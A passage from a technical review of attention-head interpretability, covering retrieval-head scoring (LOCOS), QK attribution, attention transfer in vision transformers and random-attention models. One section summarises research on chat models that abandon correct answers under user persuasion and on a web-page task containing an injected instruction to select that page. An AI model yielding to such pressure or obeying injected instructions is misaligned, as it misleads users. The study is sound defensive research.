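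This suggests that heads selected by copying also matter for paraphrasing. But there are only a handful of examples, and the output was so garbled that the masking may have damaged the model's language more generally. The result also doesn't show that the score finds all the heads needed for paraphrasing.

There is evidence that other heads can carry meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes induction heads that copy single tokens from ones that copy whole words or concepts. With the token-copying heads removed, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

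### Scoring heads by their output

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, propose a score called LOCOS that includes the OV circuit. It starts from each source position's logit contribution. If position j has attention weight αⱼ and value vector vⱼ, and u is the unembedding vector of the correct answer token, then

φⱼ = αⱼ × (vⱼW_O · u).

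The score then compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of n tokens in a text of N tokens, it is

(sum of φ inside the needle) − n / (N − n) × (sum of φ outside it).

The factor n / (N − n) scales the outside sum down to the needle's length, so a head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position scores zero. Gema and colleagues average the result over every correct answer token the model generates, using only trials in which it produced more than half of the reference answer.

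As an example, a 10-token text with a 2-token needle has n / (N − n) = 2/8 = 0.25. The "answer component" below is vW_O · u. For simplicity, it has one value for every token inside the needle and another for every token outside it. The attention-only score uses the same comparison with α in place of φ.

| Head | Attention inside / outside needle | Answer component inside / outside needle | Attention-only score | LOCOS score |
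|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07 |
| B | 0.4 / 0.6 | 3 / 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 | 1.2 − 0.03 = 1.17 |

Head A ranks first by attention, but head B contributes far more to the answer. If both heads attend most to "Tower" while the model generates "Yuki", Wu and colleagues' retrieval score is zero for both.

If a head's answer component had the same value c at every position, its LOCOS score would be c times its attention-only score. The two scores could still rank heads differently, because c can differ between heads and can be negative.

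LOCOS doesn't show where the conversion from "Tower" to "Yuki" takes place. Gema and colleagues attribute it to the head's OV circuit, but the value vector may already contain the name because of earlier layers, and the score would be the same in either case.

### Ablating the two sets of heads

Gema and colleagues tested six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They selected heads using NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions require understanding the needle's meaning, with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They then ablated the highest-ranked heads on 800 other NoLiMa questions and scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

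For comparison, they also selected heads by the retrieval score, once with literal needles and once with NoLiMa. The score was almost useless on NoLiMa, where its highest value for any head fell from 0.97 to 0.03. In Qwen3-8B, which had a ROUGE-L of 0.401 before any ablation, the results were:

| How the heads were selected | ROUGE-L without the top 5 | ROUGE-L without the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score, literal needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
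| Retrieval score, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads reduced it to nearly zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

Ablating the same LOCOS heads also reduced performance on the ordinary needle test, which asks literal questions, in five of the six models, though less steeply than on NoLiMa. So LOCOS seems to find some heads that serve both kinds of retrieval and others that matter mainly when the answer isn't a literal copy. After the ablation, the models stayed near their original accuracy on simple arithmetic and on facts they knew from training, such as which country a city is in.

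Gema and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, both scores tend to select heads in late layers, but the retrieval score also selects heads in early and middle layers. Other pairs of scores can select quite different heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two detectors. Of the heads that at least one detector selected, both selected 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model. If the two sets were the same size, they shared about 36% of their heads in the Qwen model and 64% in the OLMo model. In *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), the eight heads that best ranked documents for Llama-3.1-8B included none of the top eight from the needle test.

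### How much of the gain comes from the content

Unlike the retrieval score, LOCOS includes what a head writes, does not require tokens to match, and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these changes, Gema and colleagues selected heads with the attention-only score from the example above.

On NoLiMa, removing the top 50 heads from Qwen3-8B left a ROUGE-L of 0.337 when the heads were chosen by the retrieval score, 0.148 when they were chosen by the attention-only score, and 0.000 when they were chosen by LOCOS. A lower ROUGE-L means the removed heads mattered more to the task. More than half of LOCOS's improvement over the retrieval score in this model therefore came from using attention differently, without any information about content. Content made a larger difference in Qwen3-32B, where ROUGE-L was 0.346 for attention-only heads and 0.077 for LOCOS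 heads. LOCOS also did better than the attention-only score in Gemma-3-12B, and the two methods were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1.

The result was reversed in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads selected by attention alone reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, while ablating 20 LOCOS heads left it at 0.369. Gema and colleagues conclude that considering content makes head selection more reliable across models, but not always more effective.

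The ablation acts on the attention pattern. Gema and colleagues replaced each selected head's query with a fixed average and left W_V and W_O unchanged, so the head could no longer adjust its attention to suit the question. The damage shows that these heads have to attend to the right places. The ablation doesn't separately test what they write, although LOCOS selected them for what they write.

LOCOS picks heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them might hurt the answer whether or not they retrieve anything. To control for this circularity, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the answer's logit mostly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near its original level. But a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit from inside the needle, and removing such a head should help performance.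 A head that draws on many positions may also write nearly the same output after its query changes, because its values are still there.

The results are more mixed on other tasks. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story. But across the six models and two tasks, removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of 12 cases. On MuSiQue, removing heads selected by the retrieval score did more damage than removing LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1.

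*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), a study of vision-language models, suggests using both criteria. It separated heads that attend to the relevant image from heads whose output reveals the relevant information. Removing heads that met both criteria reduced accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that met only the attention criterion had a modest, less consistent effect, and removing those that met only the output criterion was hardly different from removing random heads. The study's output criterion differs from LOCOS, which already multiplies attention and content together.

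### Direct effects and the choice of answer tokens

LOCOS measures only what a head adds directly to the answer's logit. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers towards the right name, would rank low on this measure even though the answer depends on them. It also misses heads whose output is turned into the answer by a later MLP layer, and it may favour late layers, where less computation remains before the output.

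Gema and colleagues checked this in Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer that estimates how that layer's vectors will affect the final logits. Most high-scoring heads were still in layers 35 to 60, and two new ones appeared in layer 11. The correction accounted for only part of the advantage that attention alone had shown in this model. It closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but ablating its highest-ranked heads did less damage than ablating those of the original LOCOS.

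They also used activation patching, which includes indirect effects, on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. For each head, they took its output from a prompt containing the needle, inserted it into a run where the needle was missing or scrambled, and measured how much the correct token gained on its strongest competitor. The top ten heads were again mostly in late layers but included only two of LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

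LOCOS and patching therefore agree much more on layers than on heads. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS ranked several heads in the first layer highly, but patching did not. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or other heads may do the same job, so that changing one alone has little effect. Gema and colleagues could not tell which, and they recommend treating the LOCOS heads as important as a group rather than individually.

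LOCOS uses only tokens that match the reference answer, so a head that helps the model give a correct answer in different words gets no credit. It also considers the correct token's logit by itself, so a head that raises "Yuki" and another character's name equally can score well without helping the model choose between them. The patching test avoids this second problem by comparing the correct token with its strongest competitor, but Gema and colleagues ran it on only two of the six models because it takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS.

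## Why a head attends where it does: feature attributions and a persuaded model

The retrieval score and LOCOS can find heads that bring an answer from the right passage, but neither explains why those heads attended to it. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025 to trace how a language model computes a particular output, also left this unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built these graphs by replacing a model's MLP layers with a large dictionary of learned features. For a given prompt, the graph links each active feature to the later features and logits that it raises or lowers.

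To turn these links into simple sums, Ameisen and colleagues froze every attention pattern at its values for the prompt. A graph therefore shows what information moved between positions, but not why the heads moved it. In one example, a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" had very little influence. They suspected that "National" mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph could not show.

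### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a method called QK attribution. It relies on the attention score being bilinear, meaning that the score is linear in the reader's vector when the source's vector is fixed, and vice versa. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum with one term for each pair of a reader feature and a source feature.

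Suppose the residual-stream vector at the reading position is the sum of aᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is a feature's direction and aᵢ its activation. The vector at the source is the sum of bⱼfⱼ. Leaving out the division by √d, the score is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ fⱼᵀ).

The term in brackets measures how well two features match in this head. Each vector also includes a fixed bias and an error term for whatever the features miss, and these form pairs too.

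One of the prompts was "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The features below come from this case, but the numbers are invented.

| Feature at the last "Mary" (activation) | Feature at "Sue" (activation) | Match | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | comes after "Mary" (1.5) | 1 | 3 |
| "Mary" (2) | name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
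| name of an aunt or uncle (1) | comes after "Mary" (1.5) | 0 | 0 |
| name of an aunt or uncle (1) | name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.5 | 1 |

The score for "Sue" is 4.4. If the first "Mary" has only the aunt-or-uncle feature, with an activation of 2, its score is 1.4. If these are the only two positions, the head gives "Sue" 95% of its attention. Without the "comes after Mary" feature in the key at "Sue", that score would fall to 1.4 and the head would split its attention equally between the two.

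A high score doesn't guarantee much attention. If another token scored 6, "Sue" would get only 17% of the attention. QK attributions explain one score at a time. Kamath and colleagues can compute them for every position, including the negative terms, but they still have to search by hand for the competing tokens that mattered.

They also needed to know which heads carried each link in the graph. For a link between two features, they multiplied a head's attention weight by how strongly its OV circuit maps the source feature to the target feature, and by both activations. Like LOCOS, this combines attention and content. The method works only if each link crosses a single attention layer, so they learned a separate dictionary for the residual stream at every layer. As a result, effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for prompts very close to the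 one studied.

### Yellow bananas and red ones

In the clearest use of the method, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chat model, to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No". They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this.

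A feature for plausible properties led to "Yes" in the first prompt, and a feature for discordant statements led to "No" in the second. Both received strong input from similar features at the token "banana". With attention frozen, the graph did not clearly show why similar input led to opposite answers.

One group of heads, called concordance heads, carried the information in the yellow prompt, and another group, called discordance heads, carried it in the red prompt. In both groups, the query came from the colour and the key from "banana". Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse. The QK circuits test whether the two words fit together, and the OV circuits of the heads that attend then write the result.

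To check this, the researchers edited only the query-side inputs to these heads in the yellow prompt, adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". This is good evidence that the change in attention caused the change in answer, though it comes from very few prompts. The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 from incorrect ones. It is still unclear exactly which information at "banana" these heads' OV circuits use.

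In another case, the model chose the correct date from a list of three. Heads at the last position attended to the tokens of the right option because the keys there contained a "correct answer" feature. Kamath and colleagues supported this explanation by suppressing the feature at the right option and adding it to a wrong one. They could not fully trace how the model had computed the feature, because their dictionary was incomplete and the resulting error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

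The sum also has many terms. The researchers' account of "Mary Sue" includes two separate matches, and they still call it a dramatic oversimplification. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", they had to edit the keys for roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to stop it repeating the name. When they froze the other heads' patterns, they had to edit fewer than half as many heads, presumably because the other heads would otherwise have compensated.

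### The same heads on broader text

Like "name mover", the label "concordance head" comes from a few chosen prompts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining heads on ordinary text and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool shows where a head attends most strongly and splits the head's QK and OV circuits into features.

Earlier work had identified one head as measuring the width of a line of text, because it attends from one line break to the previous one. On broader text, it also connected the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that it has three separate functions. However, the head attended strongly within years from 1000 to 1986 but not from 1987 to 1999, a limit that neither the heat maps nor the feature pairs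 had revealed.

One head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, yet none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, its OV circuit always copied content from the attended position, while its QK circuit matched various features that marked content as relevant. Their best guess is that the head has one general function and that answering multiple-choice questions is a small part of it, but they checked only a handful of examples.

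Some differences in what heads do come from the QK circuit alone. One head, for example, matched words by sound. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream" in an earlier line, because its query contained an "-ea" sound and the key marked a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then raised the logit of a line break, as an ordinary induction head's would after an exact repeat.

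One head attended from a country's name to cities that did not belong to that country. In 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, though one was foreign, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a cosine similarity of 0.17, so W_Q and W_K had reversed its sign.

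In ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to recognise. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, which is consistent with the head responding to a mismatch between countries. But when 51 other African countries replaced "Ivory Coast", the median weight was only 0.27, so a mismatch doesn't explain all of the original weight.

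### Splitting the weights themselves

QK attributions split the vectors that enter a head, while Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the projection weights. They wrote each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. Training favoured sums in which only a few subcomponents mattered for any given input. During training, they also tested whether the model still worked when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to remove.

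W_Q and W_K jointly determine attention, so the researchers studied pairs of query and key subcomponents. An attention score is the sum of the contributions from all the pairs. Most subcomponents had weight in several heads, so one mechanism can set the attention patterns of more than one head.

In the second layer, for example, one pair produced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent strongly reduced this attention in every head where it had been substantial. The OV circuits of these heads seemed to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, but their similarities were too close to those of random matrices for this to be strong evidence. Apparently, heads that share a rule for where to attend can move different kinds of content.

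In another case, separate QK mechanisms had similar content. One query subcomponent responded to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" and matched two key subcomponents. The first key responded to "it", and the second responded most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The same four value subcomponents were most often important alongside either key, but a fifth accompanied only the second key.

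This evidence is weaker than evidence from a direct intervention, because it shows only which subcomponents matter at the same tokens. Both keys respond to "it", so some overlap in the values is unsurprising. Bushnaq and colleagues also did not establish how later layers use the information.

### Persuading a model to change its answer

In all these studies, researchers start from a head or a feature and work out what it does. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, started instead from a behaviour, in which a model answers a question correctly but gives a wrong answer after a user argues for it. They tested four open-weight chat models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 489 factual questions, each with four options.

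In the neutral prompt, the user had no preferred answer. In the persuasive prompts, the user first argued for a particular wrong option by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. Each question had nine such appeals. The model had instructions to put factual accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user. Even so, the appeals led Gemma-3 12B to a wrong answer in 34% of the cases where it had answered the neutral prompt correctly. The rate was 63% for OLMo-2 7B, and the other two models fell in between.

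To find the heads responsible, Sun and colleagues used cases in which the model had clearly switched to the promoted answer. They replaced each head's output at the end of the persuasive prompt with its output from the neutral prompt, and measured how much the probability of the correct option rose. In Llama-3 8B, replacing head 24 of layer 17 raised it by 47 percentage points, while replacing the next most effective head raised it by 12. They call the most important heads decision heads, and selected one in each model except Qwen3 4B, where they selected two.

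These heads attend from the end of the prompt mainly to the line breaks that end the options. By that layer, the vector at each line break contains information about which option it belongs to, and the OV circuit copies this information. In Llama-3 8B, multiplying an option's average vector by the OV matrix gave a vector whose cosine similarity with the head's usual output for that option was above 0.99.

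The part of the head's output that identifies the option has only three dimensions, and the four options form the corners of a tetrahedron in that space. Replacing this part in Llama-3 8B raised the correct option's probability by 50 points, while replacing the rest of the output lowered it by 0.4 points. When persuasion succeeds, the head's output jumps from one corner to another instead of moving gradually towards uncertainty.

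If the head copies whichever option it attends to, persuasion can change the answer just by changing where the head attends. The researchers tested this by restoring the neutral run's attention pattern over the list of options while keeping the persuasive run's value vectors. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention added to the probability of the correct answer.

| Model | Decision head | Whole output replaced | Only the pattern replaced |
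|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 17.24 | 47.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 29.11 | 65.9 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 18.19 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.29 | 28.0 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.31 | 36.0 | 28.2 |

The attention pattern alone produced 71 to 89% of the gain from the whole output. The rest may come from changes in the values or from attention to tokens outside the list. GPT-2's name movers and negative name movers attend to the same name but write opposite content. A decision head, by contrast, has one way of copying, and its answer changes when it attends to a different option.

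### One number for each option

Sun and colleagues then looked for a simple rule behind the attention. They fitted one direction in the reading position's vector, u_q, and one in the source vectors, u_k, to reproduce the head's scores as closely as possible. If x is the vector at the end of the prompt and yⱼ the vector at option j, the approximation is

scoreⱼ ≈ (u_q · x) × c × (u_k · yⱼ),

where c is a constant. The first two factors are the same for every option and their product is positive, so the option with the largest value of u_k · yⱼ gets the most attention. Suppose that product is 2 and the four options have values of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their scores are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the first option gets 81% of the attention among them. If an appeal changes the first two values to 1 and 2, the second option gets 85%.

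The approximation is rough. On average, 75 to 80% of its three highest-scoring positions were also among the real top three. To test whether the feature controls the answer, the researchers removed it from all the decision heads' keys and then added it back strongly at one option. They targeted each option in turn, so an edit with no effect would have produced the targeted answer 25% of the time.

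When eight standard deviations of the feature were added to the keys, Llama-3 8B chose the targeted option 56% of the time, Gemma-3 12B 76%, OLMo-2 7B 88% and Qwen3 4B 90%. Adding the feature to the values instead, with the attention weights fixed, left the rate at 25% in every model. Adding random directions to the keys also left it within a fraction of a point of 25%.

The value test shows that this feature acts through the keys, but it doesn't rule out that other changes to the values could alter the answer. Eight standard deviations is also probably a much larger change than an ordinary appeal produces. Llama-3 8B still gave other answers 44% of the time, which suggests that its single decision head is not the only route to the answer.

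### From the appeal to the decision heads

The appeal must change the feature at the options. To find out how, Sun and colleagues removed the promoted answer's name from the appeals. For example, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They kept only the edited appeals after which the model answered correctly again, then swapped the outputs of attention layers at the option tokens between the named and unnamed versions.

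The strongest effects generally came from layers several steps before the decision heads. When the researchers froze the decision heads' attention patterns during the swap, most of the effect on the answer disappeared. Copying only the changed patterns into an otherwise untouched run reproduced much of the effect. These two results are strong evidence that the earlier layers affect the answer largely by changing where the decision heads attend.

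The researchers explain less completely which earlier heads do this. They selected eight heads in each model that attended to the appeal and affected the answer. Moving these heads' outputs from the named to the unnamed version closed 72% of the gap in the correct answer's probability in Llama-3 8B, but only 12% in Gemma-3 12B. Moving them in the other direction closed 46% in Llama and 63% in Gemma. When these heads attended from the promoted option's text to the appeal, 28.6% of that attention went to pieces of the promoted name, which made up 5.5% of the appeal's tokens.

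So persuasion changes the content that earlier heads write at the options, which changes the decision heads' attention patterns through their keys. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads steer the name movers in a similar way, but through the name movers' queries.

The appeal can work without naming the answer. When the researchers replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, the appeals still led to wrong answers in 21 to 39% of cases, and the same decision heads had the largest effects. These heads also affected the model's choice in a task where it chose among four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to select it, but in Gemma-3 12B a different head had the largest effect on that task.

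The decision heads also affect answers outside persuasion. Sun and colleagues gave the models ambiguous questions, then added the evidence needed to answer them. They took the decision head's output from the prompt with the evidence and inserted it into the prompt without it. In Llama-3 8B, this changed the answer to the one the evidence supported in 44.6% of 500 cases. In Qwen3 4B, each of the two heads did this in 6% of cases or fewer.

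### Changing only the keys

Finally, the researchers trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys, leaving the original weights, queries and values unchanged. On questions not used in training, accuracy under persuasion rose from 54% to 75% in Llama-3 8B, from 68% to 80% in Gemma-3 12B, from 49% to 90% in OLMo-2 7B and from 52% to 75% in Qwen3 4B. The models kept 95 to 96% of their answers to neutral prompts. Reversing the sign of the correction made the models easier to persuade, reducing accuracy to between 7% and 37%. Because the correction changes only the keys, it has to work through the decision heads' attention weights.

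The correction had larger side effects in the web-page task. OLMo-2 7B selected the page with the inserted instruction 2% of the time, down from 47%, but it also changed 32% of its choices when no page contained such an instruction. The other models changed 18 to 25% of theirs. These changes are measured against the original model's choices, so some may have been improvements.

All the persuasion results come from four fairly small models choosing from a few listed options. A model can answer this kind of question by attending to one option and copying its identity, so the attention pattern is unusually important here. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same heads matter when a model writes an answer in its own words.

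## Models trained with copied or random attention patterns

Restoring a decision head's neutral attention pattern can undo much of the effect of persuasion, but only in a model that has already learned to use that pattern. To find out how much of a model's ability comes from its attention patterns, researchers have copied a trained model's patterns into an untrained one and trained the rest. They have also trained models whose patterns, or the weights that compute them, are random. The copying experiments mostly used image models, while the experiments with random attention mostly used language models.

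### Giving a student its teacher's attention maps

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Developers often pretrain ViTs without labels. In masked autoencoding (MAE), for example, the model learns to reconstruct the hidden part of an image from the visible part. Fine-tuning then starts from all the pretrained weights and trains the model on a task such as classification.

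In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) asked whether pretrained attention maps would be enough without the pretrained weights. They used two methods to transfer the maps from a pretrained teacher to a student network that started with random weights.

In attention copy, the teacher processes each image first, and every head in the student uses the corresponding attention map from the teacher. A student head's output is therefore A_T X W_V W_O, where A_T comes from the teacher and everything else from the student. The student can't run without the teacher, even after training. In attention distillation, the student computes its own maps, and an extra loss penalises differences from the teacher's. The student can run without the teacher once training is over.

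The main test used a 24-layer model, ViT-L, and ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

| What the student received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (training from scratch) | 83.0 |
| Maps copied from an untrained teacher | 72.7 |
| Maps copied from the MAE teacher, averaged over images | 79.7 |
| Maps copied from the MAE teacher | 85.1 |
| Maps distilled from the MAE teacher | 85.7 |
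| All the MAE teacher's weights, then fine-tuned | 85.7 |

Copying the maps recovered 78% of the gain from fine-tuning, and distillation recovered all of it. The distilled student was only partly constrained, since the extra loss applied to only 18 of its 24 layers. Using the averaged maps gave worse results than training from scratch, so the benefit depends on where heads attend in each image.

By a standard measure of similarity, the students' internal vectors were about as different from the fine-tuned model's as those of a model trained from scratch. The students therefore did not simply relearn the teacher's features. A student trained to match the teacher's residual-stream vectors instead of its attention maps reached only 81.3% accuracy.

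Copying parts of the teacher other than its attention maps also helped. Copying only its queries gave 85.6%, and copying only its keys or only its values gave 84.4%. In two other cases, copying the attention maps did worse than training from scratch. With a smaller MAE model, ViT-B, copying gave 82.0%, compared with 82.5% from scratch. With a ViT-L teacher pretrained by another method, MoCo-v3, it gave 82.5%, compared with 83.0% from scratch. Distillation did slightly better than training from scratch in both cases.

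Pretrained features mattered more when the new images differed from those used in pretraining. On iNaturalist 2017, a set of photographs of plants and animals, accuracy was 49.7% with training from scratch, 69.1% with copied maps and 75.9% with fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also tested the models on four sets of unusual images, such as sketches and deliberately difficult photographs, and distilled students did worse than fine-tuned ones on all four.

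*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) examined this weakness in smaller models trained on 100 ImageNet categories. The distilled students' attention maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the teacher's, compared with 0.50 for students that started from the teacher's weights and were free to change them. In the run that Ponnock followed most closely, the measured similarity between the rows of each map had settled by epoch 24 of 300 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy didn't reach 93% of its final value until epoch 119, and the share of accuracy that carried over to unusual images peaked at epoch 294.

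Most of the learning therefore happened while the maps barely changed. When training stopped early, the distilled students kept 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points less of their accuracy on unusual images than the fine-tuned ones, but full training narrowed the gap to 0.1 to 1.1 points. At least at this scale, much of the gap came from stopping too soon rather than from anything missing in the maps.

### A re-test with 20 teachers

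Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 pretrained teachers from 11 families. Each student was a standard ViT of the same size as its teacher. Transfer helped with seven families, by up to 13.9 points, and hurt with the other four, whether the students copied the attention or learned it by distillation. The four were DINOv2, a version of DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2, none of which Li and colleagues had tested. The worst result was 5.1 points below training from scratch.

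These students trained for only 20 epochs, so the gains partly measure how quickly they learned. A small ViT trained from scratch reached only 63.1%. With a ViT-B pretrained by MAE, distillation added 8.1 points in this short training but only 0.9 in Li and colleagues' longer training. However, when Qin and colleagues extended distillation to 100 epochs for two successful and two failing families, students from the failing families still did worse than those trained from scratch.

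The quality of the maps didn't explain the failures either. Qin and colleagues measured how well each teacher's final-layer maps located the object in an image. DeiT, a successful family, scored 51.6%, lower than DINOv2 (69.8%) and CLIP (68.9%), which both failed. Attention sinks didn't explain the failures, since DeiT and DINOv2 both have them.

Qin and colleagues also transferred the queries, keys and values separately. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to training from scratch.

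| Part transferred | DeiT-S, copied | DeiT-S, distilled | DINOv2-S, copied | DINOv2-S, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | +15.0 | +13.9 | −5.2 | −4.1 |
| Keys | +15.6 | +13.6 | −5.7 | −4.4 |
| Values | +15.3 | +14.9 | −15.9 | −8.3 |
| Full attention transfer | +12.2 | +12.4 | −3.2 | −1.5 |

With DeiT, transferring any one part alone helped more than transferring everything. The values helped about as much as the queries and keys, although a head's values are not used to compute its own attention map. Attention patterns alone therefore cannot explain the gain. DeiT had already learned to classify ImageNet from labels, which may help explain why so many of its parts were useful. With DINOv2, every part hurt performance, and the values hurt it most.

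Another test loaded pretrained DINOv2-S weights into a standard student and then trained the whole model. Loading only the attention weights reduced accuracy by 1.6 points, loading only the MLP weights increased it by 3.9, and loading both increased it by 5.7. The attention weights therefore helped when combined with the MLP weights they had been trained with, but hurt when the MLP weights were random.

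### Components missing from the student

The teachers in the four failing families had components that the standard student lacked. DINOv2 uses LayerScale, which multiplies each entry of a layer's output by a learned number before adding it to the residual stream. CLIP normalises the vectors once more before the first layer. BEiTv2 has LayerScale and a relative position bias, which adds a learned number to each attention score depending on how far apart the two patches are.

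Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the students without loading their pretrained values. Transfer then helped with all four families. For DINOv2-S, the effect of copying changed from −3.2 to +13.7 points. For BEiTv2-B, it changed from −4.5 to −2.1 with LayerScale alone, to −1.3 with the position bias alone, and to +17.9 with both.

These gains are relative to students with the same components trained from scratch. Those students did 2.3 to 3.0 points worse than standard students, so the components alone weren't improving the results. Copying from DINOv2-S with LayerScale still added 10.7 points over a standard student trained from scratch.

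Qin and colleagues conclude that a matched attention pattern helps only if the student can use it. Even when a head attends to the right patch, it must extract useful information from it, and later layers must be able to use the head's output.

The distillation results support this only indirectly, because the failing students did not fully match the teacher's attention patterns. Their maps were nearly identical to the teacher's in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three. With the missing components added, the maps matched in every layer. The failing students may have failed because they could not reproduce the patterns, could not use them, or both. Attention copy could separate these explanations, but only if the student actually received the teacher's maps.

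### Two meanings of "attention copy"

The two papers define attention copy differently. Li and colleagues copy the maps that the teacher computes for each image. Qin and colleagues describe copying the teacher's attention projection weights and keeping them frozen. Those weights produce the teacher's maps only when applied to the teacher's residual-stream vectors. A student with random embeddings and MLP layers has different vectors, so the same W_Q and W_K produce different maps. The maps also change as the student learns.

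Qin and colleagues also state that under attention copy the student's maps are the teacher's "by construction", which is true only under Li and colleagues' definition. Qin and colleagues' BEiTv2 result suggests that their students computed their own maps. Adding a position bias to the attention scores of a student that already had LayerScale changed the result from −2.1 to +17.9 points. A student that receives finished maps doesn't use its own attention scores, so the bias should have made no difference.

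If the students did receive frozen weights, the re-test shows that some students could not learn to work with the teacher's projection weights, not that the teacher's exact maps are harmful. Li and colleagues' own results are better evidence that even exact maps can fail to help, because copying from MoCo-v3 or the smaller MAE model did slightly worse than training from scratch.

"Can use" may also mean "can learn to use in the time available". LayerScale multiplies each entry of an attention layer's output by a learned number, which has the same effect as multiplying the corresponding column of W_O by that number. A student that can train W_O can compute the same functions with or without LayerScale, so LayerScale must help by changing how the student learns. If W_O was frozen, LayerScale also gave the student a way to adjust its heads' output.

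### How random query and key weights can form an induction head

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) tests small language models without help from a pretrained teacher. Its Frozen-QK model keeps W_Q and W_K at their random starting values in every layer and trains everything else. It can still learn induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

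*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, using a 128-token test on repeated random tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that an induction head needs an earlier attention layer because the repeated token and the token the head must attend to initially share no information.

In the "Mira Okafor" example, an earlier head marks "Okafor" as preceded by "Mira". *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) confirms that in ordinary left-to-right models the earlier head contributes mainly to the key. The induction head's own W_Q and W_K can therefore be random, as long as the earlier head can learn to write something that they will match.

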